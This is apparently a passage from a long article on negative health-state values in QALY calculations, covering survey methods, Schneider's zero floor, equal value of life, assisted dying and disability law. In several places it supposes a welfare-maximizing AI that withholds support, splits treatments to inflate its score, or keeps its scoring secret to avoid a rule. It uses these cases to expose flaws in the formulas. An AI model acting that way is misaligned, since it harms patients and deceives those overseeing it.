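The QALYs gained rose in all 17 decisions on cancer drugs, where most of the benefit usually comes from longer survival. They rose by 12.5% on average, and the cost per QALY fell by 11.1%. In the 11 decisions on non-cancer treatments that didn't prolong life, the QALYs gained always fell, by 37.5% on average, and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. In the other 11 decisions, on non-cancer treatments that did prolong life, the QALYs gained rose in 7 and fell in 4.

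The treatments that lost most were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE warns that 11 decisions are too few to support a general estimate, and that most of these treatments had very small QALY gains, so even a small price cut could substantially lower the cost per QALY. NICE has looked at confidential price data and doesn't expect patients to lose much access. But Lamb, writing for the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, reports that the association examined 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them.

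Biz and colleagues compared each three-level state with its closest five-level equivalent and found that the two tables also rank many pairs of states in opposite orders. A treatment that moves a patient from one state in such a pair to the other is an improvement under only one table. A system that maximizes QALYs would give the treatment under that table and withhold it under the other, even if it were free and had no effect on length of life.

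### When the average and the majority disagree

Even with perfect interviews, the average value of a state can fall below zero when most respondents value it above zero. Suppose seven of ten respondents value a state at 0.3, meaning they would rather live in it than be dead, and the other three trade away everything and get the floor value of −1. The average is −0.09. With a floor of −0.5, it would be 0.06. If a model assumed that the three respondents at the floor had true values averaging −1.5, it would be −0.24. Whether the average is positive or negative thus depends on three of the ten respondents and on the floor researchers set for them or the values researchers assume they would have given without one.

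In the British survey, state 55424 describes someone who cannot walk about, wash or dress, has severe trouble with usual activities, has slight pain and is severely anxious or depressed. The 94 usable answers for this state average −0.066, but their median is about 0.2, so at least half of the respondents put the state well above being dead. An AI that maximized welfare using the average would count every extra year in this state as a loss, contrary to the stated preference of most respondents.

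Manski and Mullahy propose replacing the average with a quantile. The 0.25-quantile, or lower quartile, is the level that a quarter of people are at or below. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and doctors already use it when they compare treatments by median survival, the time by which half of the patients have died.

A quantile depends only on how people's answers rank. The median, for example, is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, so lowering an answer from −1 to −4 or −39 doesn't change the median if it is above zero. In the example above, the median is about 0.3 whatever the three lowest answers are, and neither of the formulas for shrinking them would change it. If the quantile is above zero, the analyst doesn't need a floor or a bell curve.

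Comparing different people's answers still requires a common scale. Manski and Mullahy get one by treating a given number of years in full health as equally good for everybody, a convention the QALY already relies on. Because respondents can compare whole lives, Manski and Mullahy don't need the QALY's assumption that a state's value is the same however long it lasts.

The median method also works with simple choices between two lives, so no one has to find the exact point where the lives are equally good. Suppose 100 people consider living 10 years in a health state. Twenty would prefer immediate death, 45 (including those 20) would prefer 3 years in full health, and 55 would prefer 4 years in full health. Fewer than half value the 10 years below 3 healthy years and more than half value them below 4, so the median is between 3 and 4 healthy years, or between 0.3 and 0.4 per year in the state.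 The 20 who prefer immediate death don't have to say how much worse than death the state is.

The public British data don't include every choice respondents made, so Manski and Mullahy turned each recorded value into a range. A recorded 0.2 became 0.15 to 0.25, and every negative value became "below 0", with no lower limit. They then calculated ranges for three quantiles of the values for each of the survey's 102 states. Their results give the following numbers of states clearly below zero.

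| How the answers are combined | States below zero, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Average of recorded answers | 13 |
| Lower quartile | 26 |
| Median | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 0 |

Of the 13 states with a negative average, 7 have a median above zero and 4 have a median too close to zero to class as positive or negative. Only 43555 and 55555 have both an average and a median clearly below zero. At least three quarters of respondents gave 55555 a value of zero or less, so its negative value doesn't depend on a few extreme answers. The averages here also treat answers at the floor of −1 as exact. A Tobit model that moved those answers further down would lower many of the averages without changing the medians.

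The choice of quantile matters as much as the choice between a quantile and an average. States 55333 and 35143 have the same average, 0.228. By the median, 55333 is better, at about 0.5 against 0.4. By the lower quartile, it is much worse. At least a quarter of respondents rated it below dead, while the lower quartile for 35143 is about 0.1. People disagree more about 55333, which involves being unable to walk about or to wash and dress.

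In welfare economics, a planner who cares more about the worst off would choose a lower quantile. This choice is awkward for valuing extra years of life, because the worst off in these data are the respondents who most dislike the health state. A planner who used the lower quartile would therefore treat further life as a loss in twice as many states as one who used the average. This rule would give the most weight to the people with the bleakest view of severe illness, whether or not they had ever experienced it.

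A quantile also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If a treatment raised the three low values in the ten-person example from −1 to 0.2, the average would rise by 0.36. The median would stay at about 0.3, so a planner who looked only at the median would see no benefit in relieving the three people who were suffering most. Manski proposes comparing a second quantile when the first shows no difference, and then a third. This helps only with exact ties. If another treatment raised the median by 0.01, the planner would choose it over any amount of relief for the minority.

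Quantiles are also harder to use in practice than averages. An analyst can multiply average values by years and add up the results, but quantiles don't add up in this way. Suppose three people value one state at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and another at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Each state has a median of 0.1, so adding the medians gives 0.2 for a year in each. But the three people's own totals are 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0, which have a median of 1.0. A health service using medians would therefore need to keep each respondent's answers together and calculate totals person by person, instead of looking up one number for each state.

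## The case for using negative values as they stand

The simplest view is that economists and welfare-optimizing AIs should use negative values unchanged. If a sound survey gives a health state a value of −0.3, they should put −0.3 into the total, just as they would put in 0.3. Supporters argue that a total without negative values leaves out much of the good in relieving the worst suffering, and counts more time in that suffering as harmless or even beneficial. Both arguments depend on people considering some conditions worse than being dead. Some of the evidence that they do comes from people who are already seriously ill.

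### What seriously ill people say they would choose

The lung specialist Emily Rubin and colleagues interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between July 2015 and March 2016 for *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). All were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". The table combines the figures in Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* and The Irish Times' *What health conditions do people rank as worse than death?*.

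| Condition | How patients rated it against death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | About 70% equal or worse, over half worse |
| Relying on a breathing machine | About 70% equal or worse, over half worse |
| Unable to get out of bed | About 70% equal or worse |
| Confused all the time | About 60% equal or worse |
| Relying on a feeding tube | Over half equal or worse |
| Needing care all the time | Over half equal or worse |
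| Living in a nursing home | Over half better |
| At home all day | Over three quarters better |
| Moderate pain all the time | Over three quarters better |
| In a wheelchair | Most "much better", under 5% worse |

Nearly all the patients accepted life in a wheelchair, so they weren't dismissing every disability as unbearable. But most were not living with the conditions they rated. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin warns against taking the answers literally, because people focus on the one problem an interviewer names and may adapt to things they once dreaded. The Pennsylvania Gazette also reports that none of the 180 patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records.

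*Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) reports a study of 226 people with a limited life expectancy, who were asked whether they would accept a treatment if they would die of their illness without it. Almost all (98.7%) would accept an easy treatment that restored their current health. Of these, 74.4% would decline it if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment. When the outcome was uncertain, a risk of impairment deterred more people than a risk of death did. We would expect this pattern from people who rank severe impairment below being dead.

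Many people also want to make such choices ahead of time. In *Advance directives for medical care*, 93% of outpatients wanted an advance directive, a document that sets out their wishes in case they can't speak for themselves. They refused life-sustaining treatment in 57% of their answers about a coma with some chance of recovery, and in 87% of those about dementia with a terminal illness.

Patients can refuse treatment for other reasons, such as the burden of the treatment itself. But *Advance Care Planning*, a review by Kass-Bartelmes and Hughes for the US government's health research agency, reports that patients are more likely to refuse treatment for conditions they rate as worse than death than for those they rate as better. In the study behind that finding, the share who rated severe pain as worse than death ranged from 26% of nursing home residents to 57% of healthy older adults.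 The review also reports that some people who had said they would rather die than endure a condition didn't choose death once they had it.

### The argument from relief

Raising every negative value to zero gives all states rated worse than death the same value. In the British table from the 1990s, this would affect more than 80 of the 243 states.

Suppose a treatment moves a patient for a year from the worst state in that table, valued at −0.594, to a state valued at 0. The treatment is worth 0.594 QALYs if the values are used as they stand, but nothing if they are floored at zero. An AI that maximized QALYs with the floor would rather spend the money on moving somebody else from 0.80 to 0.81. It would assign no value to pain relief that left the sickest patients at or below zero, however much better they felt. It would also count a treatment that took a patient from −0.594 to 0.2 as a gain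 of only 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.794.

This is a strong argument against the floor, but it doesn't justify where zero is placed, because the value of relief doesn't depend on that. An analyst could use the negative values to measure relief but not to value length of life. To defend the values as they stand, supporters need a separate argument for the second use.

### When more time is a harm

Suppose two people suffer the same severe pain, which nobody can relieve, at the end of their lives, one for a day and the other for a month. Most of us would say the second person had the worse ending. That ending gets a lower QALY total only if the state has a value below zero.

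A common philosophical account of death, described in Ehlert's *Severity and death* (2024), supports this reasoning. On this account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away their future well-being, and the more it takes away, the worse it is. Ehlert accepts that death could therefore be good for someone whose remaining life would contain more bad than good.

However, Ehlert distinguishes well-being as a whole from the part that depends on health. An EQ-5D value covers only the health part, and it reflects the opinions of people who imagined the state. Someone whose health state has a negative value may have relationships, work or beliefs that make life well worth living. So the argument shows that more time can be a harm, but we can't use a value set to identify the people it would harm.

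Suffering near the end of life varies too much for an average to settle that question. *The broad spectrum of unbearable suffering in end-of-life cancer*, a study of Dutch patients, found that 28% had unbearable suffering overall and 37% had none. Besides pain, the causes included weakness, dependence on other people, loneliness and fear of what was to come, most of which have no item in the EQ-5D.

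*Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents*, a study of 120,238 people in long-term care, warns that routine efforts to extend life can leave residents in states they consider worse than death. Over five years, 32.8% became incontinent, and their median survival after that was 356 days. Rubin's patients rated incontinence among the worst conditions, but we can't infer from this that these residents found that time a burden.

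When effective relief is available, it ranks above an earlier death under negative values. Raising a patient's state from −0.5 to 0.3 for a year gains 0.8 QALYs, while dying a year earlier avoids a loss of only 0.5. Relief ranks higher whenever treatment brings the state above zero, as long as the calculation excludes the cost of treatment.

### Pain beyond the bottom of the scale

A stronger version of this view is that the published values aren't negative enough. The worst state in the newest British table has a value of −0.567, so replacing an hour in that state with an hour in full health gains the equivalent of 1.567 hours, or about 94 minutes, of full health. By these values, nobody should give up more healthy life than that for the exchange. With a value of −1, the lowest the interviews allowed, the limit would be two hours. Some people in extreme pain would surely give up more.

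Cluster headache is a good test of the scale. An attack causes intense pain around one eye for 15 minutes to three hours, though oxygen and other treatments can cut many attacks short. In *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021), Burish and colleagues surveyed 1,604 people with the condition. On average, they rated the pain of their attacks at 9.7 out of 10, and those who had been through labour rated labour pain at 7.2. The EQ-5D has no pain level above "extreme", so it can't distinguish between pains within that level. It also covers only the day on which the patient completes it, so it can miss the attacks altogether if the patient has none that day. But a pain rating doesn't measure how much healthy life someone would give up to avoid the pain, so these ratings can't supply the missing values.

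The setting people imagine also affects how many states they rate as worse than dead. *Does context matter?* asked people in three countries to choose between EQ-5D-5L states. Some respondents saw no background information, while others imagined having three months to live with limited support. The share of states rated worse than dead was higher in the second group, rising from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK. Ordinary value sets may therefore understate how bad people think these states would be for someone who is dying. But this was the bleakest of the scenarios and had the largest effect, and a health service can improve limited support.

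Lower values would also create a new danger. Suppose researchers gave extreme pain a value of −40, close to the lowest raw answer in the old British survey. Someone who spent one hour a day in such pain and the other 23 in full health would have a daily total of 23 − 40, or −17 hours. A maximizer would have a strong reason to find a treatment. If it couldn't find one, it would count every further day of that person's life as a loss, even if the person was glad to be alive.

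### A cure that outscores a saved life

Critics of negative values mainly object that improving someone's life for a year can count for more than a year of healthy life, which they find perverse. Curing someone at −0.594 for a year gains 1.594 QALYs, while saving a healthy person's life for a year gains only 1.

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure of harm common in global health, rules out states worse than death. It adds the years people lose through early death to the years they live with illness, after multiplying the years of illness by a weight for each condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as being dead. Curing someone for a year can therefore never avert more than 1 DALY, and an extra year of life never counts as a harm. The highest weight in the 2013 Global Burden of Disease study was 0.778, for acute schizophrenia.

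Researchers for that study asked the public which of two people was healthier, not which life they would rather have. Putting the dead at the bottom makes sense on a scale that measures only health. Supporters of negative values reply that such a scale can't represent the preferences of seriously ill people who would rather die than survive with severe impairment.

The arithmetic behind 1.594 is also sound. Sampson and colleagues, who want to remove death from the scale, point out that QALY gains can be measured wherever zero is set, as long as the scale has equal intervals.

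Supporters can also show that the result makes sense within a single life. Someone who values a state at −0.594 in the lead-time task considers 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state about as good as 4 healthy years. By that person's own valuation, a cure that made all 20 years healthy would be worth about 16 more healthy years, which is a larger benefit than adding 10 healthy years to their life instead.

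This answer is much less convincing when the two benefits go to different people. A patient who misses the cure may still get help later, but a patient who isn't saved dies. One person's willingness to trade years within their own life doesn't settle whose claim comes first, and some critics think ranking people this way fails to respect them as equals.

A floor at zero wouldn't fully answer the objection either. Curing someone whose state had its value raised to zero would be worth 1 QALY a year, as much as saving the life of a healthy person. To put saving lives first, a planner would have to value every state above zero or add a separate rule.

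### Counting QALYs in favour of assisted dying

In *Counting the cost of denying assisted dying*, Shaw and Morton (2020) argue that legal assisted dying would let consenting patients avoid negative QALYs, and that the resources spent on their care could produce QALYs for others who want to go on living. Organ donation might add more. They offer these points to supplement the ethical debate and don't claim that they justify changing the law. Shaw responds to the charge of callousness in Medical Xpress' *Study counts the cost of denying assisted dying* (2020), saying that the argument is about "real people with real lives who wish to avoid suffering".

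The first argument depends mostly on consent. Patients who ask for an assisted death have already judged their own situation, and the public's average value for their health state adds nothing to that judgement. The table may even give their state a positive value, which would conflict with it.

The argument about resources doesn't depend on negative values. Suppose a patient's state is worth 0.2 QALYs a year, and a year of their care uses resources that would produce 0.5 QALYs for other people. Total QALYs are then higher if the patient dies sooner. Shaw and Morton avoid that conclusion by limiting their argument to patients who consent. But the calculation has no term for consent, so an AI that only maximized total QALYs would apply it to everyone.

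Barrie (2014), in *QALYs, euthanasia and the puzzle of death*, had already argued for keeping QALYs out of this debate. Survey respondents express preferences about health states, which may not match their views about an event such as dying or an act such as killing. Barrie also considers QALY figures unreliable at zero and below, but does not object here to using QALYs to compare treatments.

The British government also left QALYs out when it assessed a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults in England and Wales. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) says that QALYs were not designed for the choice to end life. The department described the effects on individuals in words and estimated many of the effects on services in money. Jones, in *Ending life as cutting costs*, objected to the money figures too, because the savings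 arise only when patients are dead. The House of Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270 in September 2026 (Pylas, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). Opponents cited the risk of coercion and a lack of safeguards for disabled people.

Stainton (2019) argues in *Disability, vulnerability and assisted death* that a wish to die can come from a lack of support rather than from illness. Roger Foley, a Canadian with a degenerative condition, said he would be fine if he could direct his own home care. Such a service existed, but nobody had offered it to him.

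A maximizer that also counts what resources could achieve elsewhere could make the same omission on purpose. Good support might raise the value of a patient's state from −0.2 to 0.3, but use resources that could produce 0.4 QALYs a year elsewhere. The net total with support would then be −0.1 a year, which is below the zero for a shorter life, so the maximizer would withhold the support even if the patient wanted to live. Supporters of negative values who reject that choice need a rule from outside the value set, such as Shaw and Morton's requirement of consent.

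## The case for never counting a year of life below zero

Schneider would change the calculation so that an extra year of life never lowers the total and a shorter life never raises it, whatever value the public gives to the patient's health. He accepts that some people find their own condition worse than being dead, and he doesn't want anyone treated against their will. His argument is about which treatments a health service should offer to people who may want them.

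### From one's own life to someone else's

The argument starts with Alice, whose free treatment counts as a loss of 1 QALY because it adds ten years of life at −0.1 each. If the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY, the treatment would have to save more than £20,000 to pass the evaluation. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Schneider asks who would lose anything if Alice lived longer. No other patient goes without, because the treatment is free, so the whole loss falls on Alice, who wants the extra years.

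The loss comes from a survey that asked respondents to trade years of their own imagined lives, not to choose which patients should get treatment. Someone may say they would rather be dead than confined to bed and still object strongly if a health service used that answer to refuse treatment to bedridden people. To learn what the public thinks about treating others, researchers would need a different task, such as the person trade-off, in which respondents choose between helping groups that differ in size and health.

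People have authority over their own lives, so a respondent's preference is a good reason to let that respondent refuse treatment, but it gives the respondent no authority over Alice's life. Schneider would disregard a survey finding that most people wanted the health service to withhold treatment from patients like Alice, just as a liberal society would disregard a majority's wish to deny care to an ethnic minority.

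Like Rubin, Schneider thinks people judge these states badly because they focus on what they would lose. When Swedish researchers asked people to value their own current health, the resulting table had no negative values. Some economists distrust such answers because patients may have lowered their expectations. Schneider replies that lowered expectations might hide how much a treatment would help, but that it would be absurd to tell someone who finds life worth living that they would be better off dead.

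The 2020 draft adds an argument from consent. Patients can refuse life-extending treatment, so those who accept it show that they would rather live in their state than be dead. An evaluation that scores their extra years below zero contradicts their choice. The argument is persuasive for adults who choose freely and with good information, but it doesn't cover young children or unconscious patients. Schneider sets these patients aside, saying only that others should decide as the patient would have, and that public values are little help with that.

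### What one negative value does to a group

In Schneider's group example, Alice, Bob and Claire have the same disease, and their health states are valued at −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Raising Alice's value to zero lifts the average from 0.167 to 0.2. At £20,000 per QALY, the health service would then pay £4,000 for an extra year of life in this group, instead of about £3,333.

That difference can decide whether anyone gets a treatment. Suppose a drug gives each patient ten more years and costs £38,000 more than the standard treatment (the figure comes from Schneider's 2024 correction to the paper).

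| Patients in the group | Average value | QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Claire | 0.3 | 3 | £12,667 |
| Bob, Claire and Alice at −0.1 | 0.167 | 1.67 | £22,800 |
| Bob, Claire and Alice at 0 | 0.2 | 2 | £19,000 |

With a limit of £20,000 per QALY, Bob and Claire miss out on the drug only because Alice shares their disease. Raising the value of her extra years to zero brings the cost per QALY back under the limit, but it reverses only a quarter of the fall in the average. The rest occurs because the drug costs as much for Alice as for the others, while her extra years count as zero.

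The floor also works only if the analyst applies it to each patient before averaging. The group's average is already above zero, so a floor on the average would change nothing. Few evaluations publish the individual values this requires. Schneider cites a study by Scott and colleagues that did report them, for 2,073 people waiting for a hip replacement. The median value was 0.36, but 18.9% of the patients were in a state valued below zero.

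Schneider uses the British table from the 1990s to estimate that 1.5% of adults in England live in a state worse than dead. His draft put the figure at 5.1%, citing the same 2017 health survey, so the estimate is a rough guide at best. It would also change if he used another country's table, because the share of EQ-5D-3L states below zero ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe's table to 60% in Singapore's.

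Negative values sometimes appear openly in official appraisals. In 2019 NICE assessed nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. For one group of patients, four of the seven living states in the economic model had negative values, so longer survival in those states reduced the drug's estimated benefit. NICE recommended the drug that year under a managed access agreement, which lets patients have a treatment while the company collects more evidence. Schneider expects officials to use their judgement in cases this visible. For example, he thinks they would pay for feeding tubes for children with severe birth defects even if the tubes were clearly not cost-effective.

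### Three ways to change the arithmetic

Schneider would still use negative values to measure improvements in the years a patient already has, which answers much of the argument from relief. Treatments that change both the quality and the length of life remain a difficulty.

The published paper leaves the choice of method open, but the 2020 draft compares three methods. Suppose a patient would live *s* years at value *q* without treatment, and treatment adds *t* years and changes the value of every year to *r*. The ordinary QALY gain is *s*(*r* − *q*) + *tr*. The first term is the improvement in the years the patient would have lived anyway, and the second is the value of the added years. Each of the three methods changes only the second term.

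| Method | Value of the added years |
|---|---|
| Ordinary QALY | *tr* |
| Zero floor | *tr*, or 0 if *tr* is negative |
| Equal value of life | *t* |
| Health Years in Total | *t* + *t*(*r* − *q*) |

With the zero floor, twenty extra years at −0.1 score the same as one extra year, or none. Alice's free treatment no longer counts as a loss, but it doesn't count as a gain either, so a maximizer has no reason to provide it. If it cost anything, the maximizer would rather spend the money on any benefit elsewhere, however small. Schneider points out that improvements within the added years also count for nothing as long as the value of those years stays below zero. The slightest improvement in a patient's existing years outranks any number of added years in such a state.

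In 1999, Nord and colleagues proposed equal value of life, which counts every added year as 1, so Alice's treatment gains 10. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, has a related measure, equal value of life years gained. DREDF, a disability-rights group, describes it in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* as ICER's attempt to stop undervaluing disabled people's lives.

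Under this rule, health during the added years does not affect the score. Ten more years count as 10 whether the patient spends them in full health or in the worst possible state, so ten years and a day in the worst state count for more than ten years in full health. PIPC, a US patient advocacy group, likewise criticizes ICER's measure for giving less value to improvements in the quality of added years. An AI maximizing this score would also count ten more years as a gain of 10 for a patient who had refused them. Schneider's case for Alice relies heavily on her wish to live, but none of the three formulas includes what the patient wants.

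Health Years in Total, a method that Basu and colleagues published in 2020, counts each added year of life as 1 and then adds any change in quality. If a treatment adds ten years and raises a patient's state from −0.1 to 0.3, the added years count as 14, which is 10 for the years themselves plus 4 for a quality gain of 0.4 in each.

Schneider notes that the method keeps added years from counting as a loss only if no state has a value below −1. For a patient now at 0, an added year at −1.2 would count as 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. The new British table meets this condition. Under the formula in the draft, though, an added year can still count as a loss for patients who start above 0, even if no state is below −1. If a treatment adds a year at −0.8 for someone now at 0.5, the change in quality is −1.3 and the year counts as −0.3.

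Paulden and colleagues raised a different problem. Health Years in Total can violate a basic principle of rational choice, that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a patient could have 10 years at 0.5 (option X), 10 years at 0.9 (Y) or 20 years at 0.3 (Z). Measured against X, Y gains 4 and Z gains 6, so Z looks better. Measured directly against Y, Z loses 2, so Y looks better, even though the patient's prospects under Y and Z haven't changed.

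Equal value of life can also score the same outcome differently depending on whether it is reached in one step or two. Extending a life from 10 to 20 years at a value of 0.5 gains 10, and then raising all 20 years to 0.9 gains another 8, for a total of 18. A single treatment that did both would gain only 14, although the patient would end up with the same life. A maximizer that scored each step separately could raise its total by splitting treatments in two.

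*Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, a reply to Paulden and colleagues, defends Health Years in Total with the argument in its title. This argument may be reasonable when a committee compares a few treatments and can discuss an odd ranking. It is much weaker for a welfare-maximizing AI, which could change its decision about a patient because a designer added an option nobody would choose. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, also object that neither Health Years in Total nor equal value of life has well-developed foundations in economic theory.

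Schneider recognizes that all three methods add an ethical rule that doesn't come from survey data, and that they disturb the QALY's consistent exchange rate between length and quality of life. The alternative is to keep the arithmetic and change the survey, by asking patients about their own states or by using the person trade-off. He expects either change to produce much higher values, probably all positive, but any negative value would raise the same problem again.

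### The older dispute about disability

The philosopher John Harris objected more broadly to QALYs in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health, but only 7 for someone whose disability gives their state a value of 0.7. Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who already has one misfortune then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment.

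Defenders of the QALY reply that most people would give up some length of life for better health, so a year in better health must be worth more to them. They also argue that a limited budget should buy as much health as it can. In *Why the Coming Debate Over the QALY and Disability Will be Different*, Pearson (2019) adds that a single measure lets officials compare treatments for quite different conditions. ICER agrees that nobody should use cost-effectiveness to discriminate against disabled people, but says that discarding measures of quality would mean ignoring what patients report about their own lives.

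A zero floor doesn't resolve Harris's objection, because Harris's example has no negative values. It also raises the question of why Schneider stops at zero. If a respondent's view of their own imagined life can't settle what Alice's years are worth, it is hard to see how it can settle that Bob's are worth half as much as Claire's. Schneider answers that the public may have a say in how to divide scarce money. A low positive value weakens Bob's claim on the budget but still counts his survival as a benefit, whereas a negative value counts against Alice even when nobody else needs the money.

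*Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines a policy as indirectly discriminatory if it burdens a group out of proportion to the benefits it brings to others. A health service that gives Bob lower priority saves money that can help someone else, and people can disagree about whether the burden on him is proportionate. Refusing Alice a free treatment helps no one, so any burden on her is out of proportion.

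Disability groups put more of the blame on the values themselves. DREDF argues that the public confuses disability with ill health and treats disability as a medical problem, when society causes much of the disadvantage. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, argued in a 2019 report that QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities.

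The best recent evidence on the other side is *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?* (Ma, Neumann and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues compared disabled and non-disabled patients in five constructed scenarios and in 11 published evaluations for chronic diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 evaluations, the disabled group gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or got better results at lower cost. They conclude that QALYs don't inherently disadvantage disabled patients.

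Schneider could accept most of this. People in poor health often have more to gain from a treatment that improves their health, and he concedes that negative values can favour them in such cases. His objection concerns treatments that keep people alive without making them healthier, which an overall comparison can miss.

*The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2026) gives an example from Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a progressive muscle disease. In its model, a hypothetical treatment that could delay death came out less valuable than one that only delayed the disease's progression. Three of its authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, a drug company, so they have an interest in higher valuations of such treatments. The result also depended partly on the high cost of care in the added years, which a zero floor would not change.

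Even a planner who cares only about total welfare might accept a floor of zero as a general rule. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, argues that the National Health Service keeps rules such as equal access because they sustain public trust and therefore long-run welfare. Patients might well avoid a hospital if they knew its software scored their survival as a loss. But this defence depends on the rule's consequences, so a maximizer that expected to keep its scoring secret would have no such reason to follow the rule.

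### What US law allows

In the United States, critics of the QALY have won legal limits on its use. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to fund comparisons of treatments, and forbade it to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. The clause, quoted in *Legislating against Use of Cost-Effectiveness Information* (Neumann and Weinstein, 2010), also stops the government from using such a threshold to decide coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people.

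Another clause, quoted by the National Council on Disability (2021), bars Medicare from using research of this kind in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending the life of someone younger, non-disabled or not terminally ill. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 placed similar limits on how Medicare sets maximum prices for some drugs, as Lakdawalla and Doctor explain.

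A broader federal rule from 2024 covers organizations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services. They may not deny disabled people a service, or give them unequal access to it, on the basis of any "measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The wording is broad, so a hospital probably couldn't avoid the rule by having an AI system do the calculation. Academic researchers may still use QALYs to study the health of populations.

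The rule doesn't forbid measures of improvement in quality of life, which the department believes often help disabled people. It separates added years from better years much as Schneider does, but requires more than his minimum. Equal value of life would probably pass its test, but a zero floor would probably fail, because Alice's extra years would still count for less than a healthy person's.

The rule has been challenged in court. On 31 August 2026, the federal government and three states proposed a settlement that would remove its provisions on helping disabled people live in the community. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemns the settlement but confirms that it would not change the rest of the rule.

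Some members of Congress want a wider ban. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to stop all federal health programmes from using QALYs and similar measures to decide coverage, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of 'quality-adjusted life years'*. That bill didn't become law, but a new version, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, went to committee in June 2025. Congress Docket lists no action since.

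Economists disagree about whether such a ban would help the people it is meant to protect. Robert Kaplan and colleagues warned that the 2024 bill could harm people with disabilities and chronic illness. In *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*, Doctor and Lakdawalla (2024) replied that the QALY's assumptions are faulty enough to justify looking for a replacement.

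## The case for taking death off the scale

Schneider would keep the survey but use a floor to override some of its results. Sampson and colleagues would change the survey so that respondents compare health states only with one another and never with being dead. In the simplest version, the worst health state gets 0, full health keeps 1, and no value is negative. Dead people would still gain no QALYs, because they have no years of life to multiply by a health state's value.

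Their 2020 paper defends five propositions:

1. Theories of measurement and utility don't require dead as an anchor, meaning a fixed point that sets the scale.
2. Analysts can calculate QALY gains without knowing which states are worse than dead.
3. Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't need to place dead among the states of health.
4. Asking about dead makes surveys harder to run and their results harder to interpret.
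5. Other anchors are available.

The complaints about surveys are well supported. The theoretical claims run into trouble when a treatment changes how long someone lives.

### What dead does to a survey

Being dead is different from being in very poor health. Sampson and colleagues point out that if we filled in the EQ-5D-5L for a dead person, the answer might be 55511, meaning unable to do anything but with no pain or anxiety. Many national tables give that state a value above zero, the value assigned to being dead. They compare death with unemployment, which illness can also cause and which an evaluation may need to count, although it isn't a level of health. The economist Alan Williams explained the scale by saying that some people are more "alive" than others. That explanation gives some meaning to a value of 0.5, but none to −0.5.

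People's views about being dead also depend on things other than health. Sampson and colleagues cite work linking these views to a person's prognosis and to how much they care about the distant future. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, an Irish study by Barry and colleagues (2018), found that attitudes and beliefs significantly affect where people place dead. It also matters whose life is at stake. In a time trade-off study by Shah and colleagues, adults valued the worst state below dead on average when considering their own health, but about level with dead when imagining a 10-year-old. An earlier study also found higher values for children, and Shah and colleagues suggest that its respondents may simply have been unwilling to shorten a child's life.

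These attitudes can affect the value of every state. Suppose two people agree that an illness lies 60% of the way down from full health to the worst state. One of them places dead 50% of the way down, and the other places it twice as far down as the worst state. If dead is set at 0, the first person's value for the illness is 1 − 0.6/0.5, or −0.2, and the second's is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7. If the worst state is set at 0 instead, both give the illness 0.4. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* argues that setting dead at 0 may be right for each person separately without implying that everyone loses equally by being dead. The worst state has a similar weakness as a common anchor, since some people may dread it more than others.

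Surveys seem to measure the distances between health states more reliably than the distance of each state from dead. *Influenced from the start* found that changing the starting point of the time trade-off questions shifted the values of all eight states relative to dead and full health, but hardly changed their order or the relative distances between them. Such a shift can turn a positive value negative, and the paper found no way to correct for it afterwards.

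Researchers also have no agreed way to handle answers below zero. Sampson and colleagues say that it was arbitrary to shrink raw answers so that none fell below −1, that it was also arbitrary to later treat −1 as censored, and that the two choices contradict each other. They cite evidence that differences between negative values carry little meaning, although being free of anxiety must surely make some difference to someone whose other problems are all extreme. In a review they cite, 36 of 66 valuation studies had excluded answers because of how respondents handled the state "dead". Evidence also suggests that some respondents misunderstand what "worse than dead" means.

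### What could replace it

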